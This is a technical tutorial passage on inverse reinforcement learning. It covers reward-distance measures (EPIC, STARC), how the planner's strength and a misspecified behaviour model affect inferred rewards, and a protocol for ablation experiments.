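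Two changes turn A into B. The first is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. With a potential of 10 at the bridge, 5 at the tunnel and 0 elsewhere, the four rewards in A become 9, 0, 6.5 and 0. The added terms cancel over a whole trip, so the totals stay at 9 and 6.5. The second change doubles all four rewards.

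*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities. Any addition other than shaping will change the optimal policies for some combination of reward and environment.

### Shaping and shallow planners

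This equivalence assumes a planner that looks all the way ahead. A one-step planner compares only the first moves. Under reward A, the first move earns 0 for the bridge and 2 for the tunnel, so the planner takes the tunnel. Under B, the values are 18 and 13, so it takes the bridge.

Over $h$ moves, shaping adds $\gamma^h\Phi(s_h)-\Phi(s_0)$ to the discounted total. Every plan from the same starting state has the same $\Phi(s_0)$, but $\Phi(s_h)$ depends on the state where the search stops. If potentials range over 10 units and $\gamma=0.9$, this term can change the difference between two plans' totals by up to 5.9 after five moves. The maximum change falls below 0.1 after 44 moves.

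Raising planner strength can change which of several equivalent rewards is inferred. A shallow planner makes different predictions for equivalent rewards, so the demonstrations fit some of them better than others. A full planner makes the same predictions for all rewards that differ only by shaping, so the prior or the optimiser's starting point determines which one is inferred. This change is harmless if the agent that later uses the reward plans fully, but it can change the route taken by an agent that plans only one step ahead. The experimenter should therefore decide which planner will use the reward before choosing a distance measure for comparing rewards.

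### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes shaping and scale in two steps. The first step converts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a state, an action and a next state, drawn independently from distributions that the experimenter chooses. If shaping raises the potential of $s'$, it raises $R(s,a,s')$ but lowers the average reward for leaving $s'$ by a matching amount, and the two effects cancel. The same happens with $s$, and the last term removes any constant.

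The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The distance rises steeply as the correlation starts to fall from 1, so even a correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07.

Many IRL methods use rewards that depend only on the state entered. Converting such a reward to the standard form only subtracts its average, so EPIC depends only on the ordinary correlation between two lists of state rewards. In the five-state corridor, for example, the reward inferred at depth 1 has an EPIC distance of 0.36 from the true reward if all states count equally.

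Because EPIC draws next states independently of the current state, it also requires rewards for impossible moves, such as driving from the bridge straight into the tunnel. Gleave and colleagues include these moves deliberately, since they may become possible in another environment. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this requires evaluating learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Two neural-network rewards could match on every possible move and still have a large EPIC distance, which an experimenter could mistake for drift.

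Adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy in a task that ends. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists constant shifts among the changes that EPIC ignores because they preserve the best policy. This is right if the task goes on forever, because every policy then gains the same amount. But in the corridor, subtracting a constant from the depth-1 reward decided whether the agent finished or looped. The remedy is to represent the end of the task as a state that the agent never leaves, give it a reward of zero, and include it in the comparison.

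### STARC

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that use the environment's actual transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues define three steps: put each reward into a standard form, divide by its size, and measure the distance between the results. One of their standard forms uses the value function of any fixed policy $\pi$:

$$c(R)(s,a)=E_{S'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

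This is the advantage of action $a$, or how much better it is than what $\pi$ does on average. Suppose $\pi$ takes each of the driver's routes half the time. Under reward A, the start is worth 7.75, the bridge 10 and the tunnel 5. Moving to the bridge then has an advantage of $0-7.75+0.9\times10=1.25$, and moving to the tunnel has an advantage of −1.25. The driver has no choice of second move, so the advantages there are zero. For reward B the two advantages at the start are 2.5 and −2.5, and for C they are −0.1 and 0.1.

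Dividing by size makes A and B identical and C their exact opposite. The straight-line distance in the last step is then 0 between A and B and 2, the maximum, between A and C. Normalising also hides how weak C's preference is, since the two routes differ by only 0.2. If the demonstrator is nearly indifferent, small changes in the data can produce a large distance. The effect is extreme here because there is only one decision, but near-ties can also inflate the distance in larger tasks.

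Computing the value function $V^\pi$ only requires evaluating a fixed policy, which is easier than finding the best one. An experimenter should use the same accurate method to compute it for every reward, and never the inference planner under test.

| Difference between two rewards | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scale factor | zero | zero |
| Potential shaping | zero | zero |
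| Different rewards for chance outcomes, same average | usually above zero | zero |
| Different rewards for impossible moves | usually above zero | zero |

The third row covers what Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution. Suppose a turn succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure then has the same average as a reward of 5 for either outcome, so every policy earns the same on average under both. If the success rate rises to 80%, the averages become 8 and 5. STARC suits an ablation in one known environment, while EPIC is more informative if the reward will be used elsewhere.

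Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below. Regret here is the reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward function. They also argue that EPIC gives neither bound on regret as they define it. Gleave and colleagues do have an upper bound for optimal policies,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2),$$

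where $K$ is smaller if the sampled moves resemble those an optimal agent makes. With uniform sampling, $K$ can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. In a 14-by-14 maze with five actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the multiplier could then be about 31 million times $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$. The bound guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance approaches zero, but it is of little use for deciding whether a distance of 0.1 matters.

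### When a wrong noise level only changes the scale

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a false assumption that normally affects only the scale. Their expert follows the maximum causal entropy model with an inverse temperature $\eta^{\text E}$, which plays the same role as $\beta$, while the algorithm assumes a different value $\eta$. The expert's choices depend only on the inverse temperature times the reward weights $\theta^{\text E}$, so the algorithm fits

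$$\tilde\theta=\frac{\eta^{\text E}}{\eta}\,\theta^{\text E}.$$

If the expert is twice as reliable as assumed, all the weights double.

For this to hold, the maximum causal entropy model must describe the expert correctly except for the noise level, and the reward must be a weighted sum of known features. The rescaled weights must also fall within the algorithm's limit on the length of the weight vector. If the limit is 1 and the true weights have length 0.8, rescaling by a factor of 2 gives a length of 1.6, which the algorithm can't return. The best fit within the limit may then have weights in different proportions. A prior that favours small weights can also change the proportions.

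Without such a limit or prior, the result also holds for finite planning depths, because doubling the reward doubles every Q-value in the Boltzmann model. A wrong noise level then multiplies the reward inferred at each depth by the same factor. This rescaling doesn't affect EPIC or STARC distances, so the error cannot make the reward falsely appear to have drifted.

The scale still matters to an agent that weighs the inferred reward against something else, such as a fuel cost in fixed units or a preference for random choices. For the second case, Villin and colleagues bound the loss by a quantity proportional to $(\eta^{\text E}/\eta-1)^2$, which is 100 times larger for a factor of 2 than for a 10% mismatch. The result also doesn't extend to a behaviour model with no noise, because an optimal agent never makes mistakes, however its reward is scaled. This may be why assuming optimality worked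 so badly for the Boltzmann demonstrator in the mazes of Shah and colleagues.

### Four ways to compare inferred rewards

Reward distance is only one of the available measures, and each can miss a change that another would catch.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward distance | The rewards, after removing shaping and scale | Whether the change affects behaviour |
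| Return under a fixed evaluation planner | The true reward that each inferred reward earns | Changes that don't affect behaviour in this environment |
| Behaviour after the environment changes | Actions or return once, say, a road closes | Parts of the reward that the new environment doesn't test |
| Held-out likelihood | The probability of demonstrations not used for fitting | Errors in the reward that the planner compensates for |

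Return is the easiest measure to interpret, but agents that optimize different rewards can earn the same return. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the agent goes there and earns the maximum return. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

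Experiments with human demonstrators usually have no true reward to score against. An experimenter can instead plan with each of the two inferred rewards and score the plan with the other. In the driver example, an agent that follows C takes the tunnel and loses 2.5 of the 9 available under A, while an agent that follows A takes the bridge and loses 0.2 of the 6.5 available under C. These figures retain the size information that the normalised distance discards.

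Testing an inferred reward in new environments reveals more about it, but also exposes ambiguity unrelated to planning. Villin and colleagues inferred rewards in random environments small enough for exact planning, then tested each reward in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest shortfall. In one set of experiments, this shortfall was 0.18 after 100 demonstrations from a single environment and 0.03 after 100 spread over ten environments. Demonstrations from one environment leave parts of the reward undetermined, so rewards inferred at two planner strengths could lead to very different behavior in a new environment even if both planners were good enough.

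An environment with no solution can be a useful test. In another experiment, Villin and colleagues' algorithm often selected mazes for demonstration in which walls blocked every goal. If the rest of such a maze is open, the expert moves at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good. Blocking the goal can also show whether an inferred reward contains the foresight that a shallow planner lacks. If the reward is still spread along the path, an agent that plans fully with it will keep heading towards particular squares.

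Held-out likelihood can be computed without the true reward, but it requires a planner. If each reward is scored with the planner used to infer it, the likelihood measures the reward and planner together, and a shallow planner with a compensating reward can score perfectly. If all the rewards are scored with one strong planner, differences in their scale affect the likelihood. Suppose the driver chooses by the Boltzmann rule with reward A and $\beta=1$, so she takes the bridge 92% of the time. Reward B predicts 99%, which lowers the average log-likelihood per trip from −0.27 to −0.39, although the two rewards are equivalent. Refitting $\beta$ for each reward on the training demonstrations removes this penalty. Even then, likelihood is best used as a supplement, because the planner that produced the best rewards in Shah and colleagues' experiments made some of the worst predictions.

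### Keeping the evaluation planner fixed

Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, show how much return can depend on the planner that uses an inferred reward. They start from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for fooling it. Their method, IMPLANT, keeps the resulting reward, policy and value function and uses all three to plan while the agent acts:

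1. The learned policy proposes several actions.
2. The planner simulates $H$ steps after each action.
3. It adds up the learned rewards along the way and the learned value of the final state.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest total, and the process repeats.

Qi and colleagues compared this with using the learned policy alone, and with planning that kept the learned reward but replaced the policy with random actions. The table gives the average true return on three simulated robots.

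| Robot | Policy alone | Reward with random actions | IMPLANT | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,506 | 319 | 3,633 | 3,570 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,059 | −284 | 5,240 | 9,892 |
| Walker2d | 3,847 | 2 | 4,403 | 4,585 |

IMPLANT uses the learned rewards to improve on the learned policy for all three robots, even though the rewards look worthless when judged only by the second column. Qi and colleagues also tried planning with the learned reward at horizons of 0, 10, 50 and 100 steps, and intermediate horizons worked best. The planner relies entirely on the learned value function at a horizon of 0 and mostly on the learned reward at 100. They attribute the result to errors in both the value function and the reward.

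The evaluation horizon can easily change by accident in an ablation, because the same code often runs both the inference and evaluation planners with the same depth setting. Return could then change with depth even if the inferred reward stayed the same. Fixing the evaluation planner prevents this, but the choice of planner can still favour one reward over another. Suppose reward A is the driver's true reward, inference with a one-step planner returned B, and inference with a two-step planner returned A. Testing each reward with both planners gives these true returns.

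| Inferred reward | One-step evaluation | Two-step evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| B, from one-step inference | 9 | 9 |
| A, from two-step inference | 6.5 | 9 |

An experimenter who evaluated only with the one-step planner would conclude that stronger inference had made the reward worse, but there is no difference with the two-step planner.

### Noise and convergence

The distance between rewards inferred at different planner strengths is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart repeated runs at the same strength are. Such runs rarely return the same reward, and because a distance is never negative, these differences don't average out to zero. For example, if a reward has ten weights and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, two runs at the same strength will typically be about 0.45 apart before any normalisation.

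Paired runs make the comparison more sensitive. For each set of demonstrations, one can run the inference twice at strength $k$, giving $R_k$ and $R_k'$, and twice at strength $2k$, each time with a new random seed for the planner. The change beyond seed noise is

$$\Delta=d(R_k,R_{2k})-\tfrac12\big[d(R_k,R_k')+d(R_{2k},R_{2k}')\big].$$

This is half the energy distance, a standard statistic for comparing two distributions. With EPIC or a straight-line STARC distance, its average is zero if both planner strengths produce the same distribution of rewards, and positive otherwise. The formula uses the noise at both strengths because weak planners can be much noisier, as the 250-state method was in Britton and Waltmann's tests. The seeds must be independent because runs that share samples tend to miss the same routes.

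Because the paired runs share their demonstrations, $\Delta$ can reveal a change smaller than the one a new set of demonstrations would cause. Such a change is real but within the full noise floor, and collecting more demonstrations would probably help more than using a stronger planner.

A small $\Delta$ may also mean only that there were too few runs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, when they tested how far they could cut the search budget of robot planners. Their experiments involve no reward inference, but their paired test also applies here. They run the planner with the reduced and full budgets on episodes with the same starting states and goals, and count the episodes it solves with only one of the two budgets. They accept the reduced budget if there is at least a 95% probability that it lowers the success rate by no more than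 two percentage points.

On one manipulation task, a planner that scored 300 candidate action sequences per decision solved 83 of 100 episodes, compared with 85 for the full 9,000. That difference is just within the tolerance, but the smaller budget failed in 12 episodes that the full budget solved and solved 10 that the full budget failed, so the probability of meeting the tolerance was only 50%. A budget of 1,200 solved 89 episodes, more than the full budget, but its probability of meeting the tolerance was still only 91%. Likewise, a claim that a reward is stable needs a tolerance chosen in advance and enough runs to show that the change is probably smaller than the tolerance.

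Li and colleagues check their results after 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 episodes and stop as soon as a budget passes. This saves computation, but a budget can pass by chance. In one case, a budget passed after 20 episodes with a probability of 95.6%, which fell to 51% over all 100. Fixing the number of episodes beforehand is safer.

Their experiments give another reason not to rely on return alone. On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped object, planners using 8 and 30 rounds of search both succeeded 96% of the time. But their first planned actions differed in all 100 episodes, and each planner solved two episodes that the other failed.

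The outer optimiser can turn a small planning error into a large error in the reward. Suppose it estimates the slope of the log-likelihood by moving a weight 0.001 up and 0.001 down and dividing the difference in log-likelihood by 0.002. If loose planning puts each log-likelihood off by up to 0.001, the slope can be off by as much as 1, and the optimiser may stop in the wrong place. Dubé, Fox and Su (2012) warned economists that a loose inner-loop tolerance can lead to incorrect parameter estimates in a widely used method for estimating consumer demand. Their inner loop solves for the appeal of each product instead of a plan, but the outer optimiser depends on it in the same way.

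If value iteration stops once no value changes by more than $\varepsilon$ in a sweep, the values can still be off by as much as $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is 0.099, or 99 times the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance tenfold at each level is therefore a simple way to vary planner strength.

### A protocol

1. **Fix everything except the inference planner.** The features, prior, regularisation, behaviour model and starting rewards should be the same in every run. Retuning the regularisation at each strength would change two things at once.
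2. **Choose at least four planner strengths, each a fixed multiple of the last.** Depths of 2, 4, 8 and 16 would do, or 10, 40, 160 and 640 samples. Going from 10 samples to 11 would remove only about 9% of an error proportional to $1/n$. The top level should be exact planning if that is affordable.
3. **Resample the demonstrations.** Draw, say, 20 sets of whole trajectories with replacement, and use the same 20 sets at every strength.
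4. **Estimate the noise floor.** Run the inference twice on each set at each strength, with independent planner seeds. Differences between the two runs give the seed noise, and differences between sets add the effect of the demonstrations.
5. **Run the outer optimiser to the same convergence criterion each time.** Equal running time or an equal number of updates is not enough. As a check, restart the strong-planner run from the weak planner's reward. If it ends somewhere other than the original strong-planner run did, the optimiser may have stopped early or found a different peak.
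6. **Compare neighbouring strengths in pairs.** Compute the reward distance and $\Delta$ for each set of demonstrations, and compare the average $\Delta$ and its uncertainty with a tolerance chosen before the experiment. One way to choose the tolerance is to find how large a distance must be before the return changes noticeably.
7. **Cross the inference planners with the evaluation planners.** Test every inferred reward with the same few evaluation planners and put the returns in a table like the one for the driver. The evaluation planners should include the strongest one available and the one that will use the reward in practice.

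Four planner strengths, 20 sets and two seeds require 160 runs of the whole inference loop. This is easy on a small grid but infeasible for a model like the one for Google Maps. For large systems, the full protocol is realistic only in a reduced environment, with perhaps a few paired runs at full size.

Increasing $n$ by a fixed multiple each time also helps to estimate how much further the reward will move. If the error is proportional to $1/n$, each doubling moves the reward half as far as the previous one, and the remaining distance equals the last move. If $n$ is quadrupled each time, the remaining distance is a third of the last move. The estimate is unreliable if successive moves don't shrink in this way. Even if they do, a rare route or a goal just beyond the search depth can make the estimate wrong.

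## What a stable wrong reward implies

Suppose an experimenter follows this protocol, gets nearly the same reward at every planner strength, and knows that the reward is wrong. She will probably conclude that weak planning is not the main cause. Her argument needs two premises:

1. The inferred reward $R_k$ is far from the true reward $R^*$.
2. $R_k$ is close to $R_{\text{exact}}$, the reward that the same procedure would return with an exact planner.

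If both are true, $R_{\text{exact}}$ must also be far from $R^*$, so exact planning would have left most of the error in place. But the ablation alone doesn't establish the second premise, because it shows only that the reward was stable over the range of planner strengths she tried.

### How much error exact planning would leave

Rearranging the triangle inequality gives a lower bound on the error that remains with an exact planner:

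$$d(R_{\text{exact}},R^*)\;\ge\;d(R_k,R^*)-d(R_k,R_{\text{exact}}).$$

If $R_k$ is 0.6 from the true reward and moves by 0.05 when an exact planner replaces the weak one, the exact planner's reward is still at least 0.55 from the truth. With EPIC, a distance of 0.6 means a correlation of 0.28 with the true reward, and 0.55 means 0.40, so the exact planner would have raised the correlation to 0.40 at most.

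The bound is meaningful even if the behaviour model is false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a false model still implies a well-defined reward, though it may differ from the agent's own.

The bound uses the raw distance, which includes seed noise. Suppose the weak and exact runs are 0.12 apart, and two runs at the same strength are typically 0.10 apart. The noise-corrected change $\Delta$ is 0.02, but the bound has to use 0.12, which leaves at least 0.48.

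Comparing two weak planners doesn't give this distance. If $R_k$ and $R_{2k}$ are 0.05 apart, then $R_{2k}$ is at least 0.55 from the truth, but $R_{\text{exact}}$ could be anywhere. The experimenter needs either an exact run, which usually requires a smaller environment, or a good reason to trust an extrapolation.

The experimenter has to compare the rewards themselves, not just show that the weak planner predicts almost the same actions as the exact one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that for any continuous behaviour model, including the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models, similar behaviour does not guarantee similar rewards. For example, multiplying the same reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that both predict nearly random choices but rank all policies in opposite orders. Excluding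 tiny rewards doesn't help, because one can add the same large shaping term to both without affecting behaviour.

The first premise also needs evidence. An experimenter knows $R^*$ only in synthetic tests, where she chose the demonstrator's reward. With a human demonstrator, she may have good reason to think the inferred reward is wrong, for example because an agent that optimises it does something the person objects to, but she can't measure $d(R_k,R^*)$ or calculate the lower bound. She can still say that exact planning would change the inferred reward by at most 0.05, which is enough reason to stop increasing the search.

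### Other reasons for a stable reward

A reward may also be stable because the ablation had no chance of moving it.

The added search may never reach the part of the environment that matters, as when 10 and 20 samples both missed the mountain pass. Added depth can fail in the same way. If the only adjustable number in the reward is the value of a goal 12 moves away, planners of depth 4 and 8 never count that value, so changing it doesn't affect their predictions, and the optimiser leaves it where it started. One can check for this by raising the candidate reward in the suspect region by a large amount, without refitting. If the planner's predictions don't change, its search isn't reaching the region.

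All the planners may share a bias. Suppose each one uses the same value estimate for the states where its search stops, and the estimate is 10 too high everywhere in the old town. A plan that ends there after $h$ moves is then overvalued by $10\gamma^h$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the error is 9.8 at depth 2 and 9.6 at depth 4, so doubling the depth from 2 to 4 removes only about 2% of it. The error doesn't fall below 1 until depth 230. One can check for this bias by keeping the depth fixed, replacing the value estimate with one trained separately, and inferring the reward again. Planners can share other approximations, such as a coarse grid for a continuous position, and these need the same test.

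A strong prior or regulariser can hide a real change in the inferred reward between planner strengths. Suppose a driver's reward has a fixed weight of −1 on travel time and an adjustable weight on scenery, and the prior for the scenery weight is centred on 0. The likelihood peaks at a scenery weight of 1 with the weak planner and 2 with the exact one. If the prior counts for nine times as much as the demonstrations, the two estimates are 0.1 and 0.2, and the reward looks stable. With a prior one tenth as strong, they would be 0.53 and 1.05. The experimenter should therefore weaken the prior at both planner strengths and see whether the estimates move apart. A quicker check is to run the inference with no demonstrations, because if it returns much the same reward, the reward came from the prior.

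The outer optimiser may be stuck near its starting point. Running it from several very different initial rewards will often reveal this, especially if some runs end with a clearly higher likelihood than others.

Finally, the demonstrations may contain no information about the part of the reward that is wrong. For the maximal causal entropy model, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard result that expert behaviour determines a reward only up to a potential for each state. In a maze with 196 states and 5 actions, a reward that depends on the state and action has 980 entries, but the choice probabilities supply only 784 constraints, which leaves one free number per state. Some convention has to fix these numbers, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) mentions a common one, which sets the reward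 of one reference action in every state, such as zero for an outside option.

If that convention is false, the reward will be wrong at every planner strength. STARC doesn't count this error in the original environment, but the error can change the best policy once the discount factor or the transition probabilities change. Inferring the reward again under a different convention can reveal the error, because any part of the reward that changes while the likelihood stays the same came from the convention. Demonstrations from other environments can then help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that demonstrations from environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee that the reward transfers, even if they don't fully determine it.

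In synthetic tests, scoring the true and inferred rewards on the same demonstrations with an exact planner, refitting $\beta$ for each, also helps to separate these cases.

- If the true reward has the higher likelihood, the optimiser failed to find it, the prior pulled the estimate away, or the inference planner was too weak after all.
- If the inferred reward is ahead by a few log-likelihood units, the demonstrations can't distinguish the two.
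- If the inferred reward is far ahead, some assumption is false.

Under standard likelihood theory, with a correct model, plenty of data and ten well-determined weights, the best-fitting reward has a higher log-likelihood than the true one by 5 units on average, and by more than 9.2 units only 5% of the time. A lead of 40 units would be very hard to explain by chance.

### The same behaviour under different assumptions

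Once these explanations are ruled out, the experimenter knows that an assumption is false, but she can't tell which one from the stability alone. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who looks at most four moves ahead sees only the bottom reward and goes there. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. With a stronger inference planner, it would infer the same thing more precisely.

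The person might equally have made the same walk because she didn't know about the top reward, because she believed the way up was blocked, or because it really was blocked and the data don't show it. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this last problem, which they consider common in areas such as healthcare. If a record leaves out something the decision-maker could see, a nearly optimal action may look like a poor one. In all these cases the algorithm receives the same walk and makes the same assumptions, so it infers the same reward at each planner strength.

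In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns rewards into policies. Their planner is a model of the person, so it corresponds to the behaviour model, not the inference planner. A pair $(p,R)$ explains the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

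**Theorem.** For every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

*Proof.* Let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Then $p(R)=\pi$.

So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward, however much of it we observe. The planner in the proof is hard to take seriously because it describes someone whose behaviour has nothing to do with her preferences, but other explanations also fit. A person could be perfectly greedy, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does. Or she could be trying to minimise the opposite of the reward we had in mind. For any planner $p$, Armstrong and Mindermann define $-p$ by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, so the opposite reward, paired with $-p$, explains the behaviour equally well.

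Suppose that inference under $p$ returns $R_k$ at planner strength $k$. If the prior treats a reward and its opposite alike, inference under $-p$ returns $-R_k$ with exactly the same fit. The distance between $-R_k$ and $-R_{2k}$ also equals the distance between $R_k$ and $R_{2k}$, so the two rewards are equally stable and the ablation cannot distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. A short program can build the degenerate pairs from the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible explanations, and turning $(p,R)$ into $(-p,-R)$ takes only a couple of minus signs. They also argue that any pair we would accept as a fair description of a human is more complex, because it has to specify many biases in detail. This last claim is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. All claims about simplicity depend on the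 programming language used to measure it, but the short theorem doesn't rely on any of them.

The ambiguity is harmless for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares it to two physical theories that make identical predictions. But an agent that acts on the inferred reward can't treat $R$ and $-R$ as interchangeable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward inference needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply these. An experimenter therefore can't choose a behaviour model just by finding the one that fits best.

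### What the standard behaviour models tolerate

All behaviour models are somewhat false, so it matters which mistakes are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which are harmless under two standards, assuming unlimited data and exact inference. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stricter one requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

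| Assumed model | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None (even a correct model doesn't determine the ranking) |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and optimal actions most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong noise level, and others with no simple description | Only a wrong noise level |

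The optimality model is the most fragile, which is consistent with its failure on the Boltzmann demonstrator in Shah and colleagues' mazes. By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to many departures from its assumptions, but not to the short-sighted person in the grid if the top reward is the better one, because she then takes a bad action most often.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct optimal policies. Their 2024 paper shows that this is not guaranteed.

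To state the result exactly, let $f$ be the assumed behaviour model and $g$ the real one. Skalse and Abate call $f$ $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

- if $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, then $d(R_1,R_2)\le\epsilon$;
- if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, then $d(R_1,R_2)\le\epsilon$;
- $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can;
- $f$ and $g$ are different.

The first condition matters most. $R_2$ is the true reward, and $R_1$ is a reward the algorithm might infer from the resulting behaviour.

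**Theorem.** Let $f_\gamma$ be a behaviour model whose policies don't change under potential shaping with discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose the algorithm assumes $f_{\gamma_1}$ but the demonstrator follows $f_{\gamma_2}$, where $\gamma_1\ne\gamma_2$. Then, for every $\epsilon<0.5$, the assumed model is not $\epsilon$-robust to this error. This holds for the STARC distance with any discount factor $\gamma_3$ and any transition function in which actions make a difference in at least one state.

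The theorem covers all three standard models, however close $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are. On the scale used here, STARC distances run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 is the distance between the true reward and a reward that is indifferent between all policies. (Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.)

Their explanation uses a three-state environment, which we can picture as a drive home, either direct or via a shop. Here are two possible rewards.

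| | Modest reward | Extreme reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to shop | 0 | 90 |
| Shop to home | 5 | −95 |
| Start to home | 4 | 4 |
| **Value of going by the shop, $\gamma=0.90$** | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| **Value of going by the shop, $\gamma=0.91$** | 4.55 | 3.55 |

An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 can't distinguish these rewards, because they differ only by shaping. But if the driver's real discount factor is 0.91, the modest reward favours the shop and the extreme one favours driving straight home.

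The extreme reward looks contrived, which is the main reason not to read too much into the theorem. The best route changes only if the shaping potential at the shop is above 55, more than ten times the size of the rewards in the modest column. A sensible prior would rule out a potential that large. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and that restricting the allowed rewards may avoid some of the negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed.

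They prove the same result for transition probabilities. One of their examples is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so we can't tell them apart from the agent's behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

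Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large reward errors, but they also give assumptions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They support this with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that the analysis measures reward error by straight-line distance and assumes that a single reward fits the data best. Many of the results also assume strong log-concavity (roughly, that the likelihood falls away steeply from one peak), and Hong and colleagues leave open whether this usually holds.

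Villin and colleagues also find that when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective but otherwise follows the maximal causal entropy model, the inferred reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does.

The theorems show what could go wrong, but not how often it does. *Human irrationality* used random decision problems and a simulated car to compare inference that was given the demonstrator's type of irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann choice with $\beta=10$. Assuming the wrong model harmed inference far more than any of the irrationalities did when the algorithm was told about them. Skalse and Abate add that in these experiments the reward error shrank as the misspecification did. So improving the behaviour model is worthwhile even if it will never be perfect, but an experimenter with a stable wrong reward should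 also suspect the discount factor, which people often choose somewhat arbitrarily.

### Changing one assumption at a time

If the inferred reward is wrong and more planning doesn't change it, the next experiment should vary the assumptions while keeping the demonstrations, optimiser and planner settings fixed. The experimenter changes one assumption, infers the reward again, and restores that assumption before changing the next. The last column of the table lists suggested demonstrations for which the old and new assumptions would predict different behaviour.

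| Assumption | Change to try | Useful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The demonstrator looks only 4 moves ahead | A large reward 5 moves away |
| Discount factor | 0.95 instead of 0.90 | A small reward soon against a larger one later |
| Knowledge | She doesn't know that a road is closed | The same trip before and after she finds out |
| Reward features | Add one feature, such as traffic lights | Two routes that differ mainly in that feature |

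A planner's strength can change even when its settings don't. After 100 sweeps of value iteration, the error bound has shrunk to 0.003% of its initial size if $\gamma=0.9$, but only to 37% if $\gamma=0.99$. An experimenter who raised the discount factor and kept 100 sweeps would therefore also weaken the planner. Matching 100 sweeps at 0.9 takes about 1,050 at 0.99, so she should use at least 1,050 at both discount factors. Likewise, if she assumes the demonstrator looks four moves ahead, the inference planner should solve that four-move problem exactly.

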